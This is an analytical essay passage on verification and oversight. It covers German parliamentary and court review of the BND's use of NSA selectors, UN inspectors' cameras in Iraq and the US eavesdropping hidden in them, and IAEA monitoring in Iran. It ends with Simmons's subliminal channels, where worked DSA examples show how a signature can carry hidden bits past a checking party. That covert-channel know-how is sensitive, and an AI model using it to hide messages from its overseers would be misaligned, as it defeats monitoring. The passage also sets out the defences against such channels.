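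His independence was also limited. The contract let him choose his methods and reach his own conclusions, but he worked for almost four months in the BND's Berlin building with help from a BND lawyer and engineer, and he relied on the BND's account of the technology. He was also assigned only rejected selectors, so his report cannot show how many improper ones were still in use.

Germany's independent data protection commissioner sent her own inspectors to Bad Aibling and reached a harsher verdict. Her report was secret until the website netzpolitik.org published it in 2016. According to Humanistische Union's *Datenverarbeitung des BND in Bad Aibling* (2016), it listed 18 violations of the law. Some involved databases that in her view had no legal basis. The BND had used some of these databases for years and had deliberately avoided the procedure that would have brought them to her attention.

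### The court ruling of 2016

The committee had wanted to read the list itself, but the government refused and offered Graulich's report instead. The government relied on the *third party rule*, under which an intelligence service needs a partner's consent before passing on secrets the partner has shared with it. The government considered a committee of the German parliament a third party.

Graulich agreed that Germany had no right to give away the selectors. He compared them to a database under copyright law, which belongs to whoever invested in making it. His better argument was that the rule also protects Germany by stopping an American committee from reading German selectors without German consent.

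Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) and lost. The court accepted that the committee's right to evidence extended in principle to the list. But it gave three reasons why the government's interest in secrecy weighed more:

- Germany had promised the United States confidentiality, so the list was not the government's to dispose of freely.
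- The government could reasonably believe that handing it over without consent would seriously impair the work of the German services and their ability to cooperate with others.
- The government had answered the committee's questions by other means, as precisely as it could without revealing the secrets.

The Federal Constitutional Court added that its decision would not create an area without any oversight, because parliament had learned a good deal about the joint unit.

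The G 10 commission, a separate body that supervises surveillance affecting Germans, had also sued for the list. The court rejected its case on technical grounds, according to Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016). Verfassungsblog's *Streit um NSA-Selektorenlisten* (2016) criticised that decision for weakening institutional control of the government.

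### Would disclosure have ended the cooperation?

The court found only that the government's fear of serious damage was reasonable, not that the damage would occur. Judges can do little to test such a forecast, because only the government knows what its partner has said. The government also had a motive to exaggerate, since the list was embarrassing to the BND.

Still, the fear is plausible. The NSA would have had to assume that any selector it gave Germany might reach a committee of politicians from rival parties, and a leak could warn real targets. Germany depended on the NSA enough that losing even part of its cooperation would have hurt.

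The NSA tolerated a good deal of resistance in private. According to the BND, the NSA accepted its rejections without objection, although the 2,000 addresses removed in 2013 led to a serious argument. In May 2015 the BND stopped using the NSA's internet selectors for the time being because they came without justifications. This suggests that a host can refuse an operator's requests, and ask for reasons, without ending the relationship. It doesn't show that the host could have shared those requests with parliament.

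The BND's own staff found the aerospace numbers, but they searched for European government addresses only after newspapers had written about NSA spying. An outside reviewer with access to the selectors might have found those addresses years earlier. The government therefore has a fairly strong argument against giving the list to a parliamentary committee, but a much weaker one against letting a permanent, security-cleared body read it on the BND's premises.

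### The court ruling of 2020

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) came close to requiring such a body. Reporters Without Borders and others had challenged the law on the BND's surveillance of foreigners. The court held that the German constitution binds the BND even when it monitors foreigners abroad, and that the law violated the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press. Etteldorf (2020) explains in *Federal Constitutional Court upholds journalists’ complaint* that the ruling also covered cooperation with foreign services.

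People under secret surveillance seldom learn of it, so they can rarely go to court themselves. To make up for this, the judges required independent oversight by a court-like body and an administrative body that could check the whole surveillance process at random and on its own initiative. The overseers had to have their own budget, control over their staff and procedures, and all the powers they needed to do the job. The judges also said that the third party rule must not obstruct them.

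The two rulings are compatible because they concern different overseers. The government may withhold a partner's selectors from a parliamentary committee, but it may not cite the partner's secrecy to withhold them from every independent overseer. In practice, Germany can tell its partners in advance that the oversight body is part of the German side of the exchange, not a third party. But Graulich, the substitute the court accepted in 2016, fell short of the later ruling's standard because he had no permanent staff or budget and could not decide for himself to examine the selectors still in use.

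Random checks alone would probably not have found the improper addresses at Bad Aibling. If 2,000 of them were hidden among 13 million selectors, a reviewer who drew 1,000 selectors at random would have only about a one-in-seven chance of seeing any of them. The BND employee found them in 2013 because he sorted the selectors by internet domain. An overseer needs to be able to search the system the same way.

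### The Independent Control Council

Parliament changed the BND's law in 2021 and created the Independent Control Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat) to meet the court's demands. The Council answers to no ministry, and former judges on it examine the legality of certain measures before the BND carries them out. Its president, Josef Hoch, said in October 2026 that its inspectors could enter the services' buildings at any time, demand documents and question staff (dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Kontrollratspräsident sieht in Geheimdienstreform Zäsur* (2026)). Those powers would have resolved most of the complaints about Graulich's inquiry if they cover material from foreign partners, but Hoch did not say whether they do.

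In August 2026 the cabinet approved a much larger reform, which would let the BND disrupt foreign cyberattacks as well as watch them. Oversight was still divided among the Council, a parliamentary panel, the G 10 commission and the data protection commissioner, and the bill would concentrate it in the Council, according to Henrich's *Reform der Geheimdienste*. The current data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, objected that her office would lose its supervision of the BND. She said it was the only body with a complete view of how all the intelligence services and federal police forces handled data. She answered the complaint that her inspections slowed the BND down by saying that she sent three people to check a service of about 6,500 (junge Welt's *Datenschutzbeauftragte kritisiert reduzierte Geheimdienstkontrolle* (2026)). Her office's inspectors had found the 18 violations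 at Bad Aibling, which supports her case.

Nina Warken defended the bill as the minister responsible for the BND. As a member of parliament, she had co-sponsored the motion that set Graulich's questions. She argued that Germany could not rely permanently on help from friendly foreign services, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundeskabinett beschließt Geheimdienstreform* (2026). The Bundestag passed an amended version on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions.

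## United Nations inspectors in Iraq and nuclear cameras in Iran

Unlike Australia and Germany, which were hosting an ally, Iraq and Iran had to admit inspectors whose job was to catch them breaking rules, and whose findings could reach governments that might bomb them. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A treaty required Iran to accept nuclear inspections, and in 2015 Iran agreed to stricter ones in return for relief from sanctions. Both countries accused the inspectors of serving their enemies. American officials eventually admitted that this was partly true in Iraq, but nobody has produced comparable evidence in Iran.

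### The monitoring system in Iraq

The Security Council gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). UNSCOM had to destroy weapons and then monitor Iraq over the long term to make sure it did not build new ones. Iraq accepted the monitoring only in November 1993, two years after the Council approved the plan for it.

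The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) describes how inspectors listed and tagged equipment that had both civilian and military uses, such as the fermenters in a vaccine factory, then returned to check that it was still there and being used as Iraq claimed. Between visits, they monitored the sites with cameras, air samplers and aircraft. UNSCOM planned to cover about 30 missile, 50 chemical and 75 biological sites.

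By the spring of 1995, staff at a monitoring centre in Baghdad could watch distant sites through 107 remote-controlled cameras, according to the United Nations. About 80 people worked at the centre. The Iraqi government had rebuilt it for UNSCOM and put up its radio mast, work that would have given the government a good opportunity to plant microphones. UNSCOM carried out a security review after the builders finished.

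UNSCOM depended on governments for much of what it used. Germany lent three helicopters and two transport aircraft with their crews. Other governments donated computers and building materials, and lent experts for at least 90 days at a time. In March 1995 UNSCOM was $13 million short of what it needed for the year. With so little money, it could hardly turn down free equipment or insist on choosing the technicians who came with it.

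UNSCOM reported that Iraq had cooperated fully in setting up and running the monitoring, but at the time Iraq was still hiding much of its past work on biological weapons. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1996) warned that cameras and samplers could not replace trained inspectors on site.

### Two American eavesdropping operations

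In early 1999 American newspapers described two separate operations, which later accounts often run together.

| | Radio scanners and automatic receivers | Antennas hidden in the camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| What they picked up | Coded radio traffic of Iraq's security forces | Microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and army units |
| UNSCOM's leaders | Approved the scanners in 1996 | Denied knowing of the antennas |
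| American officials | Confirmed the operation in January 1999 | Refused to confirm or deny it on the record |

Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former American marine, suggested that inspectors carry commercial radio scanners to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, agreed. Inspectors recorded the radio traffic and took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. Most of the official admissions about the scanners appear in a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas copied to a mailing list of anti-sanctions campaigners in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*.

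The security forces that hid the weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about one would also learn about the other. Ekeus told members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

The United States took over in March 1998. It replaced the scanners with automatic receivers that followed the frequencies the NSA cared about and sent the results to the agency by satellite. American officials said they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. They called the extra intelligence a bonus. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), published the day before, reported the administration's denial that it had worked with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

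UNSCOM could not check whether the NSA was giving it everything relevant. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and only to UNSCOM's chairman and his deputy. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and look at the raw material. UNSCOM was the operator in Iraq, but it was also giving cover to an American system without being able to see what that system was told to collect or what it produced.

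Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused the United States of withholding intelligence from UNSCOM. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, because of security concerns about him. Ritter also said that Britain withdrew its staff from the operation when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data, according to The Village Voice's *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*. A British intelligence officer told the newspaper that another reason was resentment that the NSA had broken a code used by British and French peacekeepers in Bosnia.

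### The hidden antennas

Gellman (1999) made the more serious allegation in the Washington Post of 2 March. In the camera system's first years, inspectors had to drive to the sites to collect videotapes. With Iraq's consent, UNSCOM then began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman dates this change to March 1996, but UNSCOM had described live viewing a year earlier, so some of the radio links were probably older.

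The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, according to Gellman's sources. They hid antennas in the relay stations and placed some stations near important points in the Iraqi army's microwave network. Microwave beams are narrow and run from hilltop to hilltop, so they are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, repeatedly clashed with the relays' chief designer, who told UNSCOM very little about his "maintenance" trips. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

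An American official told Gellman that the United States wanted its own access so that it would not depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspections but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery unlikely.

Gellman's evidence came from documents and unnamed officials. In January a senior official had said that the United States "didn't put people on U.N. teams to be agents". By March the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department had all declined to repeat such a denial. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether information had been withheld from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

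Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the relay stations stood outdoors, and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents were "dismantling these stations all the time" and would have noticed anything that did not belong. This is a serious objection, but relay stations contain antennas anyway, and an extra one might not have looked out of place. Some independent evidence also suggested that somebody was transmitting. UNSCOM's technical staff detected unexplained bursts of radio that coincided with flights by American U-2 spy planes. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported home that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it, but received no explanation.

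The account therefore seems likely to be right in outline, though it is less certain than the scanner operation. If it is right, being allowed to take the equipment apart did not protect the host.

### How the inspectors lost Iraq

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's disarmament work on 5 August 1998, according to the United Nations (1998), five months before the newspapers published their evidence, although Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of espionage for years. On 16 December Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, withdrew his staff because American and British bombing was about to begin. Later press reports often wrongly said that Iraq had expelled the inspectors, as FAIR, an American media-criticism group, has documented. The cameras stopped working as a monitoring system when the staff left.

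In an earlier article, of 6 January, Gellman (1999) reported that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, had obtained evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped the Americans eavesdrop. Press reports also said this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

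Before December, Iraq had wanted to move from disarmament to long-term monitoring. The bombing and the scandal hardened its position, according to Inter Press Service, and it refused to let the inspectors back. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) cites a CIA report that Iraq had disconnected the cameras and air sensors. The CIA had difficulty accurately assessing Iraq's weapons programmes. The United States had gained some intelligence about Iraqi troops but lost the monitoring of more than 300 weapons plants and laboratories. The bombing contributed to that loss as much as the spying did.

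### The reforms under UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly where it could, rather than borrow them from governments (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*). It said governments should still give the inspectors intelligence, but the relationship should be "one-way only", and nobody should use the monitoring system for anything outside its mandate. The panel also wanted independent funding, independent purchasing of technology, and written specifications for every device installed in Iraq.

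Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA. One of them was Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told Duelfer about the hidden antennas so that headquarters staff would not interfere.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* (2008). UNMOVIC put its inspectors on the UN payroll and accepted intelligence from governments without sharing any in return.

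These two rules would have worked better against the scanners than against the hidden antennas. Under a one-way rule, inspectors could not have carried home recordings for the NSA to search for its own purposes. But the antennas worked without any inspector handing anything over. To prevent a repeat, the UN would have had to buy its own relays and have its own engineers maintain them, so the panel's advice about purchasing was at least as important as the rule on intelligence.

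A UN contract also cannot guarantee an inspector's loyalty. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, said in 2002 that he could not rule out spies on his team and would remove any he found, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. Even under one-way intelligence sharing, the panel accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to ask a government to clarify what it had told them, and such questions can reveal what the inspectors are looking for. Inspectors returned to Iraq only in November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left, and had less than four months before the American invasion.

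### How the IAEA protects its cameras

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. It cannot keep an inspector beside every machine, so it uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide, by its own count. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the inspectors' last visit.

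The newer cameras sit inside tamper-indicating cases, which show inspectors whether somebody has broken in. They have long-lasting batteries in case the power fails. Each camera encrypts its pictures and marks them so that the IAEA can detect a forged or altered recording. The next case explains the cryptography. Depending on the agreement, the camera either sends its data to the IAEA or stores it until an inspector arrives.

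The cameras and seals are meant to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been. If inspectors weigh and seal a drum of uranium, and the seal and recordings are intact a year later, they can be confident that no one emptied and refilled it. Encryption and seals protect the record from forgery, but the host can still refuse to hand it over.

### The compromise of 2021

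The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran responded in stages, and in February 2021 a new law was about to end the extra inspections the deal had introduced. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes the temporary arrangement that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated two days before those inspections were due to end. The agency's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, with Iran storing the data, and ordinary treaty inspections would continue.

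Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions. Otherwise, the footage would "be deleted forever", according to an Iranian statement quoted by the United States Institute of Peace. Iran could therefore use the recordings to bargain, and the IAEA had some hope of filling the gap later. Without the recordings, it could not use its means of detecting forgery.

In May the two sides extended the arrangement to 24 June. Grossi wrote to ask what would happen next, and by 25 June he had received no answer.

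Cameras also need servicing, because memory cards fill up and batteries run down. By September, Grossi reported, Iran's refusal to let inspectors service the equipment was "seriously compromising" the IAEA's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge (Arms Control Association, *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*). He went to Tehran and obtained another deal on 12 September. It let inspectors reset the equipment, but the footage would stay under seal in Iran until the parties restored the 2015 agreement (USIP, *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*).

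### The Karaj cameras

In June 2021, an apparent act of sabotage hit a site at Karaj where Iran made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the four IAEA cameras there, and one camera's data storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Iran then claimed that the attackers had used the cameras to plan the sabotage. It offered no evidence, according to *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2021), and the IAEA denied the claim.

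Grossi showed journalists a sample camera in December. "Cyberattack is not possible," he said, because the camera had no connection to a network, and physical tampering would leave a trace, according to The Jerusalem Post. This rebuts the charge that someone hacked the cameras, but an inspector could still have passed on pictures the agency had collected. The IAEA had not had access to the workshop since February, though, and Iran was holding the recordings made after that, so any information the agency leaked would have been at least four months old.

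The IAEA also agreed to let Iranian security and judiciary officials examine a sample camera while its inspectors watched (19 December, according to IAEA 2021). This resembles the certification that treaty engineers recommend, in which the host checks a device before admitting it. The host can learn little from one sample about the cameras that inspectors eventually install, unless it can pick the sample from the same batch. The concession was still reasonable, and Iran agreed to new cameras.

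Iran did not release the footage. Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the state news agency IRNA (2021) that the two sides would jointly seal the memory cards and that the IAEA could not see what was on them. Another Iranian official, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, said the IAEA would get no data unless the nuclear deal was fully restored, according to Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*.

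Iran soon moved the Karaj equipment to other sites. The IAEA could see that the machines sent to Natanz were under seal and not running. Crisis Group noted in 2022 that, without the recordings, the agency could not confirm whether a new workshop at Isfahan had started production. In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by having 27 of the agency's cameras taken down. After that, many activities were no longer recorded at all, even on footage kept in Iran.

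### What a gap in the record destroys

Suppose inspectors counted 5,000 centrifuges on the day the cameras stopped. A year later Iran lets them back and shows them 6,400. It says that it made 1,500 and scrapped 100. With $N_0$ for the first count, $P$ for production, $B$ for machines scrapped and $N_1$ for the second count, the number missing is

$$H = N_0 + P - B - N_1$$

With Iran's figures, this is 5,000 + 1,500 − 100 − 6,400 = 0. But Iran is the only source for $P$. If the workshops could have made 200 centrifuges a month, the true value of $P$ might be as high as 2,400, and up to 900 centrifuges could be somewhere else.

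If sealed recordings exist, inspectors can watch them and count what was produced. Without recordings, they have to estimate production from purchase records, leftover materials and interviews, nearly all of which the host supplies. This can narrow the estimate but is unlikely to remove all uncertainty. Returning inspectors can establish what is still in the building, but they can't determine from that what left while they were away.

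Uranium is easier to account for in one respect, since inspectors can weigh whatever Iran presents. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA estimates that this could supply up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, or about 44 kg for each. If Iran later presented nine-tenths of the stock and said that bombing had destroyed the rest, the missing tenth could be enough for a bomb. Inspectors might have to dig up a collapsed tunnel to check Iran's account.

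### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the attack with a critical report, an accusation he rejected. Some also claimed that the IAEA had passed information to Israel, which public evidence has neither confirmed nor ruled out. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the law took effect in early July.

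A new war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the nuclear power station at Bushehr that month but none of the bombed sites. On 13 November Grossi urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return.

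Grossi said on 18 November that the IAEA had gone about 18 months without continuous knowledge of Iran's uranium stocks at the sites attacked in June 2025, and could not confirm that the programme was peaceful (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the figure of 440.9 kg describes the stock on 13 June 2025, not today's, and that a failure to verify is not proof that Iran has diverted anything. It also reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the attacks began first. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is and has no earlier monitoring record of it to restore.

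Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He added that the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

The danger exists whether or not his suspicion about motives is correct. The IAEA reports to its member states, which include the United States and Israel. An honest account of which tunnels collapsed and where the uranium survived would help either of them choose what to bomb next. A rule like UNMOVIC's against sharing information with intelligence agencies would not solve this, because the inspectors' official findings would still be useful to an attacker.

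### Whether suspicion was the cause or a pretext

If a host shut inspectors out because it feared spying, one would expect the restrictions to follow the evidence of spying, apply to the suspect equipment, and ease when the operator offered reassurance.

Iraq's behaviour before 1999 fits this poorly. It blocked the disarmament inspections, which threatened its remaining secrets, while the camera network that allegedly contained the antennas kept running until the bombing. Iraq also had an obvious reason to resist, since UNSCOM kept catching it in false declarations. The spying probably mattered more after the bombing. Once American officials had confirmed the scanner operation, Iraq had a good argument against readmitting UNSCOM, and its supporters on the Security Council had much less to say in UNSCOM's defence.

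Iran imposed its restrictions in February 2021, four months before the attack on Karaj, and openly tied them to American sanctions. The later dispute over the cameras is the closest thing to a direct test of whether reassuring a suspicious host restores access. The IAEA let Iranian officials examine the equipment, and Iran allowed new cameras but kept the recordings. Reassurance therefore restored access that Iran might have denied out of suspicion, but not access to the recordings, which Iran was using to bargain.

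Iran's fears may still have been sincere. Saboteurs had attacked Karaj, and the Iraqi case had shown that an intelligence service could use international inspectors as cover without their chief's knowledge. Butler said privately in 1999 that such "piggybacking" could only help those who reject serious arms control. State Department spokesman James Rubin argued that Iraq was unique because other countries accept inspection voluntarily. But that difference makes the precedent more damaging, because countries that consent to inspection can also withdraw their consent.

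By late 2026, the bombing had become a much stronger reason for Iran to keep inspectors out than anything the cameras might have done. Gharibabadi's conditions concern the end of the war, so the IAEA cannot meet them by improving its cameras.

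## How a sealed treaty sensor can be shown to send only what was agreed

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a simpler version of the same problem years before anyone accused the UN's relay stations in Iraq of hiding antennas. Sandia was designing sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union could leave on each other's territory to check compliance with treaties, such as a ban on nuclear tests. A sensor buried near a test site would record tremors and send the readings to the country that installed it. The host would have agreed to share those readings, and would want proof that the sensor was sending nothing else.

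### What the operator and the host each need

The operator needs authentication that detects repeated or delayed readings as well as forged or altered ones, according to Simmons in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*.

Encryption can protect the operator against forged messages. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit message with 16 zeroes appended, all encrypted together as one block. The operator decrypts each block and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeroes, so a host that made up a block at random would succeed about once in 65,536 attempts. But the host cannot read the encrypted blocks, so it cannot tell whether they contain seismic data or something else, such as a recorded telephone call. If the operator shares the key, the host can read the blocks but can also encrypt false ones.

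Using two keys seemed to satisfy both sides. The sensor encrypts each message with a key that stays sealed inside it. The host has a second key that decrypts the messages, but cannot use it to work out the first. The host reads each message, checks that it contains only the expected reading, and passes it on. Simmons called this "authentication without secrecy".

A digital signature does the same job more conveniently. The sensor sends the reading unencrypted, along with a number computed from the reading and a *private key*. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check that number. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public keys for treaties with many members. Each state can then check the data without holding a secret that would let it forge them.

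The private key still has to stay secret for years in a box that the host's engineers can reach. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, warn that protecting even a small secret inside a device is much harder than protecting the integrity of public information. Anyone who extracts the key can forge everything the device sends. Attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of what software it is running, usually has the same weakness.

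### One missile among a thousand silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Here the United States was the host and the Soviet Union was the operator.

ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) summarises the plan from one of Simmons's later accounts. Trucks would keep driving between the silos, some carrying missiles and others dummy loads, so that the Soviets never knew where the 100 missiles were. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with a sensor, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The Soviets would query all 1,000 units and should receive no more than 100 answers of "missile". The experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia,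 which was helping with the hardware. Simmons then noticed that the Soviet module could hide extra information in the Americans' answers.

A leak of only ten bits would have been enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, because ten bits can take 1,024 different values. If each signature leaked one bit, the Soviets could identify a silo after ten messages. That might be too slow if they queried the silos once a day and the trucks moved the missiles every week. If each signature leaked ten bits, they would need only one message.

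Simmons's simplest design used two encrypting keys where the host believed there was one. Blocks made with either key decrypt to the same message, so the host reads the expected answer and finds nothing hidden. The operator encrypts the same message with both keys to see which one the device used, with the first key meaning 0 and the second meaning 1. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*. In this version, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery, so a forger facing the 16 zeroes would succeed about once in 32,768 attempts.

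Simmons introduced the idea to other cryptographers in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). As Pierson and Robertson retell it, two prisoners may exchange letters only through a warden who can read them. The prisoners need a way to check that the warden has not forged a letter, and that check gives them a place to hide information from him.

According to ScienceBlogs, the NSA thought the channel worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, and the Americans dropped the missile plan because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubted that the arms treaty of the time limited Minuteman missiles and suspected that Simmons had confused them with a later type. Even if the reader is right, the flaw would apply to any missile.

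### How a digital signature can carry a message

Digital signatures turned out to have much more room for hidden messages. One example is the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), as Simmons (1994) describes in *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA*.

The DSA uses three public numbers, $p$, $q$ and $g$. The signer has a private key $x$ and condenses the message into a number $H$. For each signature the signer also picks a fresh random number $k$, which has to stay secret. The signature consists of two numbers:

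$$r = (g^k \bmod p) \bmod q$$

$$s = k^{-1}(H + xr) \bmod q$$

Here "mod" means the remainder after division, and $k^{-1}$ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by $k$ and divided by $q$. Anyone who knows $x$ can rearrange the second equation to recover the random number:

$$k = s^{-1}(H + xr) \bmod q$$

Nothing in the signature shows whether the sensor chose $k$ at random, so $k$ can itself be the message.

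As a small example, let $p = 23$, $q = 11$, $g = 4$, $x = 3$ and $H = 5$, and let the secret message be 7. The sensor sets $k = 7$. Then $r = 8$, because $4^7 = 16{,}384$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The inverse of 7 is 8, because $7 \times 8 = 56$ is one more than a multiple of 11. Therefore $s$ is the remainder when $8 \times (5 + 3 \times 8) = 232$ is divided by 11, which is 1. The signature is (8, 1). The operator computes $1 \times (5 + 3 \times 8) = 29$, divides by 11, and gets the remainder 7, which is the secret message.

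If the secret message were 2, the signature would be (5, 10). Both signatures are valid for the same reading, and the host has no reason to prefer either. In a real system, the numbers are far too large for the host to find $k$ by trial and error. With a $q$ of 160 bits, $k$ could hold almost 160 bits of hidden text, which looks random if the operator encrypts it first.

Simmons counted bits to explain why signatures in the ElGamal scheme, an earlier relative of the DSA, have room for hidden text. A signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. One third of the bits carry the message, and the equivalent of another third protects it from forgery, which leaves a third for the hidden text. The hidden text therefore doesn't weaken the signature, although it did in the version with two encrypting keys.

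The receiver needs $x$ to read the channel, and anyone with $x$ can also forge the sensor's signatures. An operator that installed the key itself already has $x$, so it can read the channel. But the data is less useful as evidence to other governments, because the operator could have signed a fake reading that shows a nuclear explosion.

A slower channel works without sharing $x$. The sensor tries different values of $k$ until $r$ is even to send a 0 or odd to send a 1, which takes two attempts on average. In the example above, $k = 7$ gives an even $r$ and $k = 2$ gives an odd one.

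The textbook *Applied Cryptography* describes a more ambitious version, in which a dishonest manufacturer puts the DSA into a sealed chip that leaks its user's private key. Each signature hides 14 bits. Ten of them are a piece of the 160-bit key, and the other four identify which of the 16 pieces it is. If the chip picks the pieces at random, the manufacturer should have the whole key after about 54 signatures. The chip would have to try about 16,000 values of $k$ for each signature, so the user might notice the delay unless the chip did the work in advance.

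Either side of a treaty could use this trick. A host that supplied the signing chip could learn the operator's key and forge readings, so each side has reason to distrust a chip made by the other.

### Letting the host help choose the random number

The obvious remedy is to take the choice of $k$ away from the sensor. The host cannot simply choose $k$ itself, because anyone who knows $k$ can calculate the private key from an ordinary signature. In the example, $x = r^{-1}(sk - H) = 7 \times (7 - 5) = 14$, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The host and the sensor can choose it together instead:

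1. The sensor picks a secret number $a$ and gives the host $A = g^a \bmod p$.
2. The host picks a random number $b$ and gives it to the sensor.
3. The sensor signs using $k = ab \bmod q$.
4. The host checks that $r = (A^b \bmod p) \bmod q$ before it lets the message leave.

If $a = 5$, the host receives $A = 12$. If it then picks $b = 8$, the sensor has to use $k = 40 \bmod 11 = 7$. The host calculates $12^8 \bmod 23 = 8$, so it expects $r = 8$. The sensor fixed $a$ before it received $b$, so it could not control the result. With numbers of realistic size, the host cannot work out $a$ or $k$.

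The sensor could still report a fault and start again whenever $r$ was odd and the hidden message required an even number. This would take about one restart for each hidden bit, so ten restarts could reveal a silo. A host that counted faults would quickly notice a sensor that restarted every day, but might blame ten faults in a year on bad weather. The exchange also requires the sealed unit to accept input from the host, which gives the host a way to attack it.

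A sensor could also hide messages outside its signatures. The last digit of a seismic reading is mostly noise, so the sensor could replace it with part of a message. To prevent this, the parties can agree to round the readings before the sensor signs them. The host can also forward everything at fixed hours so that the timing carries no information. These measures don't block channels that nobody has thought of.

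### Revealing the keys afterwards

With ordinary one-key encryption, the operator could give the host the key to each message as soon as the message had arrived. The host would then read the message and confirm that it contained nothing extra. Simmons pointed out that the host has to trust the operator until then, and that the risk may be unacceptable if the message is very long. He saw no way to avoid this, since a host that had the key earlier could use it to forge messages.

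Late disclosure is more complicated with the DSA. Once the operator hands over $x$, the host can recover every $k$ the sensor used, but it cannot tell a random $k$ from one that is an encrypted message. The parties would have to agree beforehand on a formula that generates every $k$ from one secret starting number. The operator would eventually disclose that number too, and the host could recompute every $k$ and compare the results with the values the sensor used.

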